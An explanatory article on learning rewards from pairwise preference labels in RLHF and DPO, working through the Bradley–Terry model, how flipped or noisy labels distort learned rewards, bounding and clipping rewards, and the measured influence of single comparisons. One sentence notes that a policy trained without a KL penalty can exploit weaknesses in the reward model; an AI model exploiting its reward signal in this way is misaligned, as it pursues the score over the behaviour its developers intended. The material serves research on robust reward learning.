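# Bounded rewards and noisy labels in learning from preferences

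## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and how often are the labels wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high rewards become more frequent. The reward is easy to define in a board game, where a win counts as one and a loss as zero. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Learning from preferences, which language-model developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these choices into a reward.

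Some comparison labels are wrong, and the learned reward has no natural units, so engineers often rescale it, cut it off at a limit or squash it into a fixed range before training on it. How well this protects against a wrong label depends on how the reward is learned from the labels and on the kind of mistake.

### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better clip. One network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour consistently with their choices, and a second network, the policy, trained on those scores. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The two networks trained side by side. Language-model developers usually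 fit the reward model first, using comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and then optimise the policy against it, according to a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026).

The bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards at each step. Write g for the reward gap, meaning the learned reward of the option labelled better minus that of the option labelled worse. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

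loss = −log σ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)).

The loss is 0.13 when the option labelled as better scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Each training step therefore raises that option's score relative to the other's.

The policy stage maximises the average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

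Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training and π_ref the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. The weight β sets the price of change. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from the text it learned on and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

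π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting policy gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, with learned rewards 0 and 2 and β = 1. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so B's share rises to 45%. If B's learned reward were 4, its share would be 86%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so if the reward scale is inflated, the penalty is effectively weaker than intended.

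### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook. Because annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time, the constant can differ between prompts, for example +7 for every answer to a cooking question and −3 for every answer about tax. The ideal policy does not change either, since the constant cancels between exp(r/β) and Z(x). Raw scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable, which matters when someone applies one fixed cutoff to all of them. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation partly for this reason.

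Comparisons also don't determine the reward's units. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the choice probability as σ((r(A) − r(B))/q), with a noise scale q that varies by prompt. Multiplying the rewards and q by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. The usual loss sets q to 1. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1 and careful annotators have q = 0.1, the reward model that best fits their choices has a gap of 10 between the worst response and the best.

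The loss also does not keep the scores inside the true reward's range. If nine annotators out of ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap g between the two scores is log 9 ≈ 2.2. If all ten do, no finite gap is best, because log(1 + e^(−g)) keeps falling as g grows. The same is true of any pair with a single label, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that preference datasets often hold just one comparison per prompt. In practice, the scores are restrained because the network shares its parameters across prompts, developers commonly stop training after one pass through the data, and some add a penalty on large weights.

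Solving the closed form for the reward gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, which is why much of the evidence on wrong labels comes from DPO experiments.

### Four ways for a label to mislead

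Noise experiments need a precise definition of a bad label, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides several. It is a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks in which a simulated teacher, a program with access to the true reward, labels pairs of clips in place of a human. The teacher first checks whether to skip the pair, then whether to call it a tie, then picks a winner, and finally may flip the answer. Its "rationality constant" multiplies the true rewards inside the Bradley–Terry formula, so the teacher picks at random when the constant is zero and always picks the clip with the higher total reward when it is infinite.

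| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with rationality constant 1 |
| Mistake | Behaves as Oracle, then flips the answer with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip reaches a threshold reward |
| Equal | Labels the pair half and half if the totals are within a threshold |
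| Myopic | Behaves as Oracle, but discounts reward by 0.9 for each step before the clip's end |

Stoc produces *close calls decided by chance*. When the true totals differ by 0.2, it picks the worse clip 45% of the time; when they differ by 5, it does so less than 1% of the time. These rates match the Bradley–Terry model. How often the worse clip is picked shows the size of the gap, so a dataset without any such picks would be harder to calibrate.

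Mistake produces *uniform flips*, with the same 10% error rate on every pair, from the hardest to the most obvious. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition, in which each label is reversed with probability η, the flip rate. If the choices follow Bradley–Terry, the recorded label favours A with probability η + (1 − 2η) · σ(r(A) − r(B)), which never drops below η however bad A is. Christiano and colleagues included such a minimum in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

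*Errors that depend on the example* have no dedicated B-Pref teacher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) define them through an error probability ρ(x) that changes with the input, and argue that complex or ambiguous prompts are mislabeled more often. For example, labelers may miss a subtle bug in a long program. Where ρ(x) exceeds one half, most labels are wrong, and collecting more of them makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

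The Myopic teacher produces *systematic bias*. If one clip earns a reward of 1 ten steps before its end and another earns 0.5 at its last step, the discount shrinks the 1 to 0.35, and the teacher always prefers the worse clip. Its labels contain no randomness, so neither repetition nor majority voting exposes the problem. Human judges may also be systematically biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that labels scatter around one stable preference, and proposes that they shift with the rater's state.

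### How often annotators disagree

The most direct way to check for wrong labels is to ask the same person the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference for each pair and reported the opposite with probability η, independently each time, the two choices would agree with probability (1 − η)² + η², and 68% agreement would mean η is 20%. This is only a rough figure, because the sample is tiny and a move to "about the same" counts as a change. It also doesn't separate close calls from slips.

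Agreement between people varies widely across datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations in two datasets. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. Weighted kappa, an agreement score on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for a newer dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They recruited specialists, but they also computed the score after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. The 0.890 therefore measures agreement among the remaining labels, not how often people agree when they first see a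 pair.

Estimates of outright error vary even more. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which a trained classifier finds implausible, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

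Nobody verified the flags by hand. The method of Pan and colleagues also scores each response on its own, but a response can lose its comparison without being bad. The two high figures therefore probably overstate the number of reversed labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the HH-RLHF test data with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which classified 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs as mislabelled. That is half the Cleanlab figure for the same collection, and it also depends on which judge is used. When two more AI models reviewed the same pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them. The number of pairs judged mislabelled fell from 191 with one judge to 118 when at least two had to agree and 38 when all three did.

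### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Liang and colleagues found agreement of 57% to 76% among human annotators, AI annotators and the labels of a summarisation dataset, and they interpreted this as roughly 25% to 45% noise. That interpretation assumes that one of the two parties being compared is always correct. If both instead flip labels independently at the same rate, the formula above gives flip rates of about 14% to 31%. Even this lower range assumes that every pair has a right answer.

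Often a comparison has no right answer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement by hand and found that more than 75% of cases involved things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in a response, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the 40% are not mistaken, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes should learn a reward gap of log 1.5 ≈ 0.4. Developers commonly keep only the majority vote, which turns the 60–40 split into a unanimous label, so a larger gap always fits better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models separated divisive pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed, and training on every individual vote did not fix this.

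The opposite mistake is to treat every stable-looking label as a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper also reports that annotators with more consistent harm ratings rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency did not scatter evenly around a shared average. This may be partly because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

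No public dataset comes with a verified flip rate. Experiments that reverse 10% or 20% of labels use plausible error rates for ordinary human comparisons, but they simulate only uniform errors.

### Three places to put a bound

A designer can bound the reward model's output, for instance by ending the network with a sigmoid so that every score lies between 0 and 1. The bound then applies during fitting. Two scores can differ by at most 1, so the model can't predict a preference with more than σ(1) ≈ 73% confidence unless the designer also changes the scale inside the Bradley–Terry formula.

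Bounding the *loss* limits how much any one comparison can add to it, without bounding the scores. The ordinary cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of a label approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability of any label above 5% and the loss on any comparison below −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

The remaining option is to bound the *reward given to the reinforcement learner*, after the reward model is trained. In the example with responses A and B, clipping B's reward from 2 to 1 cuts its final share from 45% to 23%. Clipping has this effect whether the 2 was deserved or came from a wrong label, and it does not change the reward model.

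## How far can one mislabelled comparison move a learned reward?

The effect of one mislabelled comparison depends mostly on how one-sided the other labels for that pair are. A wrong label barely changes the learned reward if the other labels are evenly split, but can change it a great deal if they all agree, in the extreme case without limit.

### One flip among a hundred

Suppose annotators compare response A with response B n times, and A wins s of the comparisons. Let g be A's score minus B's. The cross-entropy loss over all n labels is

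s · log(1 + e^(−g)) + (n − s) · log(1 + e^g).

The loss has slope n · σ(g) − s in g, so it is lowest where σ(g) = s/n, which means g = log(s/(n − s)).

If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is log 99 ≈ 4.60. Recording one of those wins the wrong way round lowers the gap to log 49 ≈ 3.89, a drop of about 0.70. If A wins only 50 of the 100, the same mistake lowers the gap from 0 to −0.04. The first drop is almost 18 times the second.

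The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, n · p(1 − p), where p = s/n. It is 25 for the even split and only 0.99 for the 99–1 split. A flip changes the slope of the loss by exactly 1 in both cases, so the minimum shifts by roughly 1/(n · p(1 − p)), or 0.04 for the even split and 1.01 for the lopsided one. The second figure overshoots the true 0.70 because the loss curves more sharply as the gap shrinks. A gap of 4 predicts that A wins 98.2% of the time, and a gap of 5 predicts 99.3%. A hundred labels give little basis for choosing between those two gaps, so a single label can change which one fits better.

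### The sigmoid of the gap

At the best fit, σ(g) equals s/n, so the flip moves the sigmoid of the gap by exactly 1/n in both cases, from 0.99 to 0.98 in the lopsided one and from 0.50 to 0.49 in the even one. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in the denominator of 1/(n · p(1 − p)), so the sigmoid is flattest where the labels determine the gap least precisely. This cancellation is the main reason a bounded transformation evens out the influence of wrong labels.

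The result is exact only for the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. A tanh of the same gap flattens faster, so the flip from 99 to 98 wins moves it by 0.0006, compared with 0.04 for the flip from 50 to 49. Clipping the gap at 2 removes the effect of the flip from 99 to 98 entirely.

The sigmoid also has to act on the gap, which is A's centred reward when B is the reference response. The zero point of raw scores is arbitrary, so A might score 104.6 and B 100. The sigmoid of each raw score would then be 1 to dozens of decimal places, and the preference for A would disappear.

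### A comparison with matched slopes

The sigmoid σ(g) has a slope of only ¼ at zero, so it might reduce the effect of mislabelled comparisons just because it shrinks every reward. Multiplying it by 4 removes that advantage, and subtracting 2 makes the output zero when g is zero. The resulting function, 4σ(g) − 2, rises as steeply as g around zero and levels off at −2 and 2.

The table shows how each version affects the trained policy, with β = 1 and a starting policy that produces A and B equally often. Under these conditions, the trained policy's odds of A against B are e raised to A's reward minus B's.

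| A's wins out of 100 | Learned gap | Slope-matched sigmoid | Odds of A from the learned gap | Odds of A from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 49 | 0.00 → −0.04 | 0.00 → −0.04 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| 90 → 89 | 2.20 → 2.09 | 1.60 → 1.56 | 9.0 → 8.1 | 5.0 → 4.8 |
| 99 → 98 | 4.60 → 3.89 | 1.96 → 1.92 | 99 → 49 | 7.1 → 6.8 |

On the evenly split pair, one flip has a similar effect under the learned gap and the sigmoid. On the most lopsided pair, it halves the odds under the learned gap but cuts them by only 4% under the sigmoid. Multiplying the learned gap by 0.43 would also bring 4.60 down to 1.96, but the flip would still move the rescaled gap by 0.30, compared with 0.04 under the sigmoid.

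Odds can exaggerate the sigmoid's benefit. In the 99–1 case, the flipped label lowers A's share of the responses from 99% to 98% under the learned gap and from 87.7% to 87.2% under the sigmoid, and few users would notice either change. The flip matters more when the starting policy rarely produces A. If it does so 1% of the time, training on the learned gap raises A's share to 50%, or to 33% with the flipped label. Training on the sigmoid raises it to only 6.7%, or 6.4% with the flipped label, so the share is very stable but the policy seldom gives an answer that 99 out of 100 comparisons favoured.

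A smaller β magnifies the effect of a flipped label on the odds. At β = 0.1, the flip from 99 to 98 wins divides the odds by about 1,100 under the learned gap and by 1.5 under the sigmoid.

### When every label agrees

Flipping one of ten unanimous labels lowers the best-fitting gap from infinity to log 9 ≈ 2.20, so one wrong label can change the learned reward by an unlimited amount. The sigmoid of the gap falls from 1 to 0.9, a change of 1/n again, and its slope-matched version falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

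The KL penalty does not protect against this, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes this point and describes an alternative from Gheshlaghi Azar et al., *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. There, the policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its response, which cannot exceed 1. For two responses that serve equally often as the opponent, the log odds move from their starting value by (p − ½)/β. Flipping one of n labels changes this by 1/(βn), however one-sided the labels are.

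With more than two responses, flipping one label can also change the learned gap between a pair whose own label was not flipped. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Ford's 1957 proof that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beat one in the other. Suppose three responses are compared once per pair, and A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. A never loses, so its score goes to infinity. If the label between A and C is flipped, the three results form a cycle and all three scores are equal, so A loses its lead over B.

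Regularisation keeps the gap finite. A ridge penalty adds (λ/2) · g² to the loss, and Fang and colleagues note that it guarantees a unique solution whatever the labels are. For the ten unanimous labels, λ = 0.1 gives a gap of 3.36, which falls to 1.99 after one flip. With λ = 1, the gap falls from 1.63 to 1.24. A flip can never move the gap by more than 1/λ, because the penalty alone gives the loss a curvature of λ. The penalty also shrinks justified gaps. Nine wins out of ten support a gap of 2.20, but λ = 1 reduces it to 1.24. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. Adding one imaginary win for each side gives a gap of log 11 ≈ 2.40 before the flip and log 5 ≈ 1.61 after it.

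Early stopping limits the gap by ending training while the gap is still growing. If gradient descent starts at g = 0 and takes steps of size 1 on the average loss, the gap after one step is 0.5 with ten agreeing labels and 0.4 with one of them flipped. After ten steps the gaps are 2.26 and 1.70, and after a hundred they are 4.6 and 2.2. By then the gap with the flipped label has settled, while the unanimous gap keeps growing, so the apparent effect of one label depends on when training ends. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reports that many methods stop once the reward model reaches a set accuracy, because human labels are too scarce to hold some back for validation. But accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the gap, since on the unanimous pair it is already 100% after the first step.

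A mislabelled comparison can move the learned reward furthest when it is the only label for that pair. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The third option wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, the fitted reward places it infinitely far above the first.

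Bounding the reward does not help in this example, because with n = 1 a shift of 1/n covers the sigmoid's whole range. With the slope-matched sigmoid, option 1 as the reference, β = 1 and equal starting shares, the policy chooses the third option 84% of the time if that option's one label is wrong and 9% of the time if it is right. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest shifting the labels towards the model's own predictions after each pass through the data. This preserves the evidence from pairs with many comparisons while leaving a lone comparison with little effect.

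### From one pair to a network

Because a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters θ, a wrong label on one pair changes the gaps on others as well. Statisticians describe such effects with *influence*, the rate at which a fitted quantity changes when one training example receives slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. For example i,

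influence on θ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H plays the part that p(1 − p) played for a single pair. To find the influence on some other quantity, such as the gap on another pair, one multiplies by that quantity's own gradient.

With the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient from one comparison is −σ(−g) · ∇g, where g is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other. The weight σ(−g) is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. If the model scores the better response 5 points higher, a correct label has a weight of 0.007 and a wrong label has a weight of 0.993, about 150 times as much.

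The weight never exceeds 1. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, study the same weight in DPO. They prove that as the probability the model gives a label falls towards zero, the label's influence levels off at a constant above zero, whereas under a *redescending* loss the influence would fall to zero. This limit is consistent with the infinite jump on unanimous data because the proof assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. On unanimous data the curvature shrinks to zero, so even a limited pull can shift the gap by any amount.

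Flipping a label replaces −σ(−g) · ∇g with σ(g) · ∇g. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, a paper on robot learning, warn that altering one label "will dramatically change the optimization direction" for its pair. The size of the change is easy to state: the two weights add up to 1, so the gradient shifts by exactly ∇g, whatever the gap was. With N comparisons in the dataset, a flip on pair i therefore moves the gap on pair j by about

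−(1/N) · ∇gⱼ · H⁻¹ ∇gᵢ.

A mislabelled comparison causes a large shift in the learned rewards for another pair of responses when the two pairs differ in similar ways and few other comparisons involve that difference. In the simple case of a reward model with frozen features and one final layer of weights, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey.

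Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with one comparison each, the two responses always differ only in length and by the same amount, and the longer one wins 900 times. A model with a single weight for length fits a reward gap of log 9 to every pair. Flipping one label changes all 1,000 gaps by 0.011. If every prompt had its own separate score, the flip would reverse one infinite gap and leave the other 999 unchanged. Sharing parameters makes the error much smaller on the mislabelled pair but spreads it to every similar pair. It doesn't reduce the error for a comparison with a feature that appears nowhere else, such as the only one in a rare language, because the fitted gap is still infinite and a flipped label reverses it.

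In this setting, the 1/n rule holds only on average. To a first approximation, flipping a label moves the predicted probability for that pair by an amount called the pair's leverage, and the leverages of all comparisons add up to the number of fitted weights. The average shift is therefore the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B. If a final layer of that width were fitted to 40,960 comparisons, the average shift would be 0.1, as if annotators had judged every pair ten times. This calculation applies only when the features are frozen and the fitted weights are finite. When developers train the whole network, the weights usually outnumber the comparisons, and regularisation and early stopping have to limit the shift.

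### Measured influence of single comparisons

The most direct measurement comes from the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used influence to find the votes that mattered most, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The weight σ(−g) is close to 1 for upsets like these. GPT-4-1106-preview had also been in more comparisons than any other model, so a small sample did not cause the change.

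This was a search for the worst case. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change the leader. Applying a bounded, increasing function to the scores would not have prevented any of these changes, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

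The evidence for reward models is less direct. Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on HH-RLHF and estimated how much each comparison raised the loss on a validation set of concise, helpful answers. People then reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Another 38 of the harmful ones had correct labels. Some of those may have been estimated as harmful only because they favoured a long answer, which the validation set was built to penalise. The estimates also rely on an approximation of H⁻¹, and they can't be checked against the exact influence because computing it is infeasible for a model of that size.

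Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether removing harmful comparisons improves a reward model. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, removed the 10% with the most harmful influence and trained again. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which is within the sampling error for their 1,000 test pairs. When they ignored curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, the method found harmful examples about as well as random choice. This fits the two-response calculation, where a flip changes the slope by the same amount everywhere and the difference between a shift of 0.04 and one of 0.70 comes only from the curvature.

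Neither study measured how far a score moves when one label is flipped and the reward model is retrained, so we know the size of that effect in a large network only from approximations.

A mislabelled comparison can shift the gap a lot while doing little harm. Wu swapped the labels on 30% of a dataset's pairs. Swapping the pairs with the clearest preferences reversed 23% of a reward model's preferences, while swapping the closest pairs reversed 40%. In the small example, going from 99 wins to 98 moves the gap by 0.70 but leaves A far ahead, whereas going from 50 to 49 moves it by only 0.04 and puts B in front.

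## What do random label errors do to a reward learned from many comparisons?

Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of any single wrong label, but not the effect of a constant error rate. If every label has the same chance of being reversed, the learned reward converges to values that differ from the true ones. For a single pair of responses, the better one still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. With three or more responses, the learned rewards also depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

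### The gap with unlimited labels

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability P, and recording errors reverse each label with probability η. A wins a recorded comparison either because the person chose A and the label survived, or because the person chose B and the label flipped:

P′ = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P.

As the number of labels grows, A's share of the recorded wins approaches P′, and the best-fitting gap approaches log(P′/(1 − P′)). Since P′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(P − ½), A stays ahead when η < ½. At η = ½ the labels are pure chance, and above that the order reverses.

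Because B's recorded share never drops below η, the fitted gap cannot exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 2.20 at η = 0.1.

| True gap | Learned gap, η = 0.1 | Learned gap, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 0.85 |
| Infinite | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Random flips thus compress the learned reward even if the designer applies no bounded transformation. If g is the true gap and g′ the learned one, then tanh(g′/2) = (1 − 2η) · tanh(g/2). As a function of g, g′ has slope 1 − 2η at zero and flattens towards the cap. A smaller β can make up for the lower overall scale, but it can't restore the original ratios between gaps. At η = 0.1, true gaps of 2 and 8 differ by a factor of 4, but the corresponding learned gaps differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

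The cap on the reward gap applies only in the limit of many comparisons. If everyone prefers A and 10% of labels flip at random, all ten labels in a batch of ten will still favor A 35% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

Someone who knows η can recover the true gap from P by inverting the formula. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds this correction into the training loss, so that the loss averaged over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The paper assumes a known flip rate in its theory and tunes the rate by cross-validation in practice. Near the cap, a small error in η greatly changes the estimated gap. If A wins 89.5% of the recorded comparisons, the estimated gap is 5.1 with η = 0.10 and 4.0 with η = 0.09, while with η = 0.11 no finite gap could produce that win rate.

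Close calls decided by chance don't cause this distortion, because they fit the Bradley–Terry model and unlimited data recovers the true gaps.

### Three options that no longer fit together

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The true reward gaps are 2.20 each, so A leads C by 4.39 and beats it 98.8% of the time. Flips at η = 0.1 turn these rates into 82%, 82% and 89.0%, which correspond to gaps of 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. The first two gaps add up to 3.03 rather than 2.09, so no single set of rewards fits all three rates. Flips shrink the large gap by more than they shrink the two smaller gaps combined.

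The fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A leads B by 1.28 and C by 2.56. If they never compare A with C, A's lead over C is 3.03. If nearly all their comparisons are between A and C, that lead is close to 2.09. Without flipped labels, it would be 4.39 in all three cases.

Random label flips preserve the order of the options when annotators compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its recorded number, and with balanced comparisons a higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins. Flips change each option's expected share of wins from w to η + (1 − 2η)w, which keeps the shares in the same order. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that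 rankings by score and by wins can differ when some pairs are missing, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

When some pairs are never compared, flipped labels can reverse the order of learned rewards. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At a flip rate of η = 0.1, the learned reward places A 2.05 above D. It also places B 1.12 above C and C 1.12 above D, which puts B 2.24 above D and so ahead of A. Yet people would choose A over B 73% of the time. Adding more labels on the same three pairs would not correct the order, but adding the same number of direct comparisons between A and B would.

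Language-model datasets are far from balanced, since many prompts have only one comparison. Fang and colleagues report that even when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, whether all the scores converge together to their true values depends critically on which options annotators compare. Flipping labels uniformly at random violates this model, which their proofs assume.

The distortion arises when training converts win rates into log odds. The approach of Gheshlaghi Azar et al. avoids it by using the win rate against a fixed opponent as the reward. Flips at rate η change this reward from w to η + (1 − 2η)w. Maximising the changed reward with a KL penalty of β is the same as maximising the true win rate with a penalty of β/(1 − 2η). A flip rate of 10% thus has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.125, and the designer can cancel it by choosing a smaller β. This works only if the flip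 rate is the same for every pair and there are enough labels to measure the win rates.

### How many more labels flips require

Flips also make the right order harder to detect. If people prefer A 60% of the time, its recorded win rate is 0.10 above one half without flips and 0.04 above at a flip rate of η = 0.3. The standard error of a win rate from n labels is at most 1/(2√n), so it takes about 100 labels for a lead of 0.10 to reach two standard errors and about 625 for a lead of 0.04. In general, flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2η, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

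This rule applies to close pairs. When one response is much better than the other, label errors make the size of the gap much harder to measure. At a true gap of 4, the weaker response wins 1.8% of clean comparisons, and these rare wins are the only evidence of how large the gap is. With a flip rate of η = 0.1, it wins 11.4% of the recorded comparisons, and most of those wins are errors. Even if the flip rate is known, an equally precise estimate takes about nine times as many labels as it would with clean data.

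Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar result for whole policies. They assume that a response's log-probability is linear in d features, apart from a normalising term, and that the starting policy covers those features well. When trained with the corrected loss on n comparisons, the policy falls short of the best achievable reward by an amount of order

(1/(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n).

Keeping the shortfall constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons. The proof also requires bounded scores. Before rescaling, the variance of the corrected loss is η(1 − η) times the squared difference between the losses for a label and its opposite. With cross-entropy, this difference equals the size of the gap between the two scores, so the variance can grow without limit if the scores are unbounded.

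The corrected loss is not the only way to obtain a guarantee. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary losses, including that of DPO. In their model, the network turns each prompt into a vector, and the vectors form two clusters on a sphere. One of two possible answers is right for the first cluster and the other for the second. A number γ measures how tightly the vectors gather around their cluster's centre. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are far enough apart and the N training examples satisfy

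η ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is at most c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))). Here d is the length of the vectors and c is a constant.

The final bound does not depend on the flip rate η, so flips below the threshold do not change the guaranteed accuracy. More data moves the threshold closer to one half. For loosely gathered clusters, the required sample size N grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors. Near η = ½, the expected error rises almost linearly towards 50%.

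Im and Li saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour and reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for statements about making acausal trades, where the centres of the two clusters were 18.3 apart, than for statements about removing safety precautions, where they were 5.1 apart. These are simple two-way choices, much easier than judging long answers. The theorem also concerns only whether the order is right, so a model can satisfy it while its reward gaps are heavily compressed. It covers only the early part of training, so it does not apply to a model that has memorised the flipped labels.

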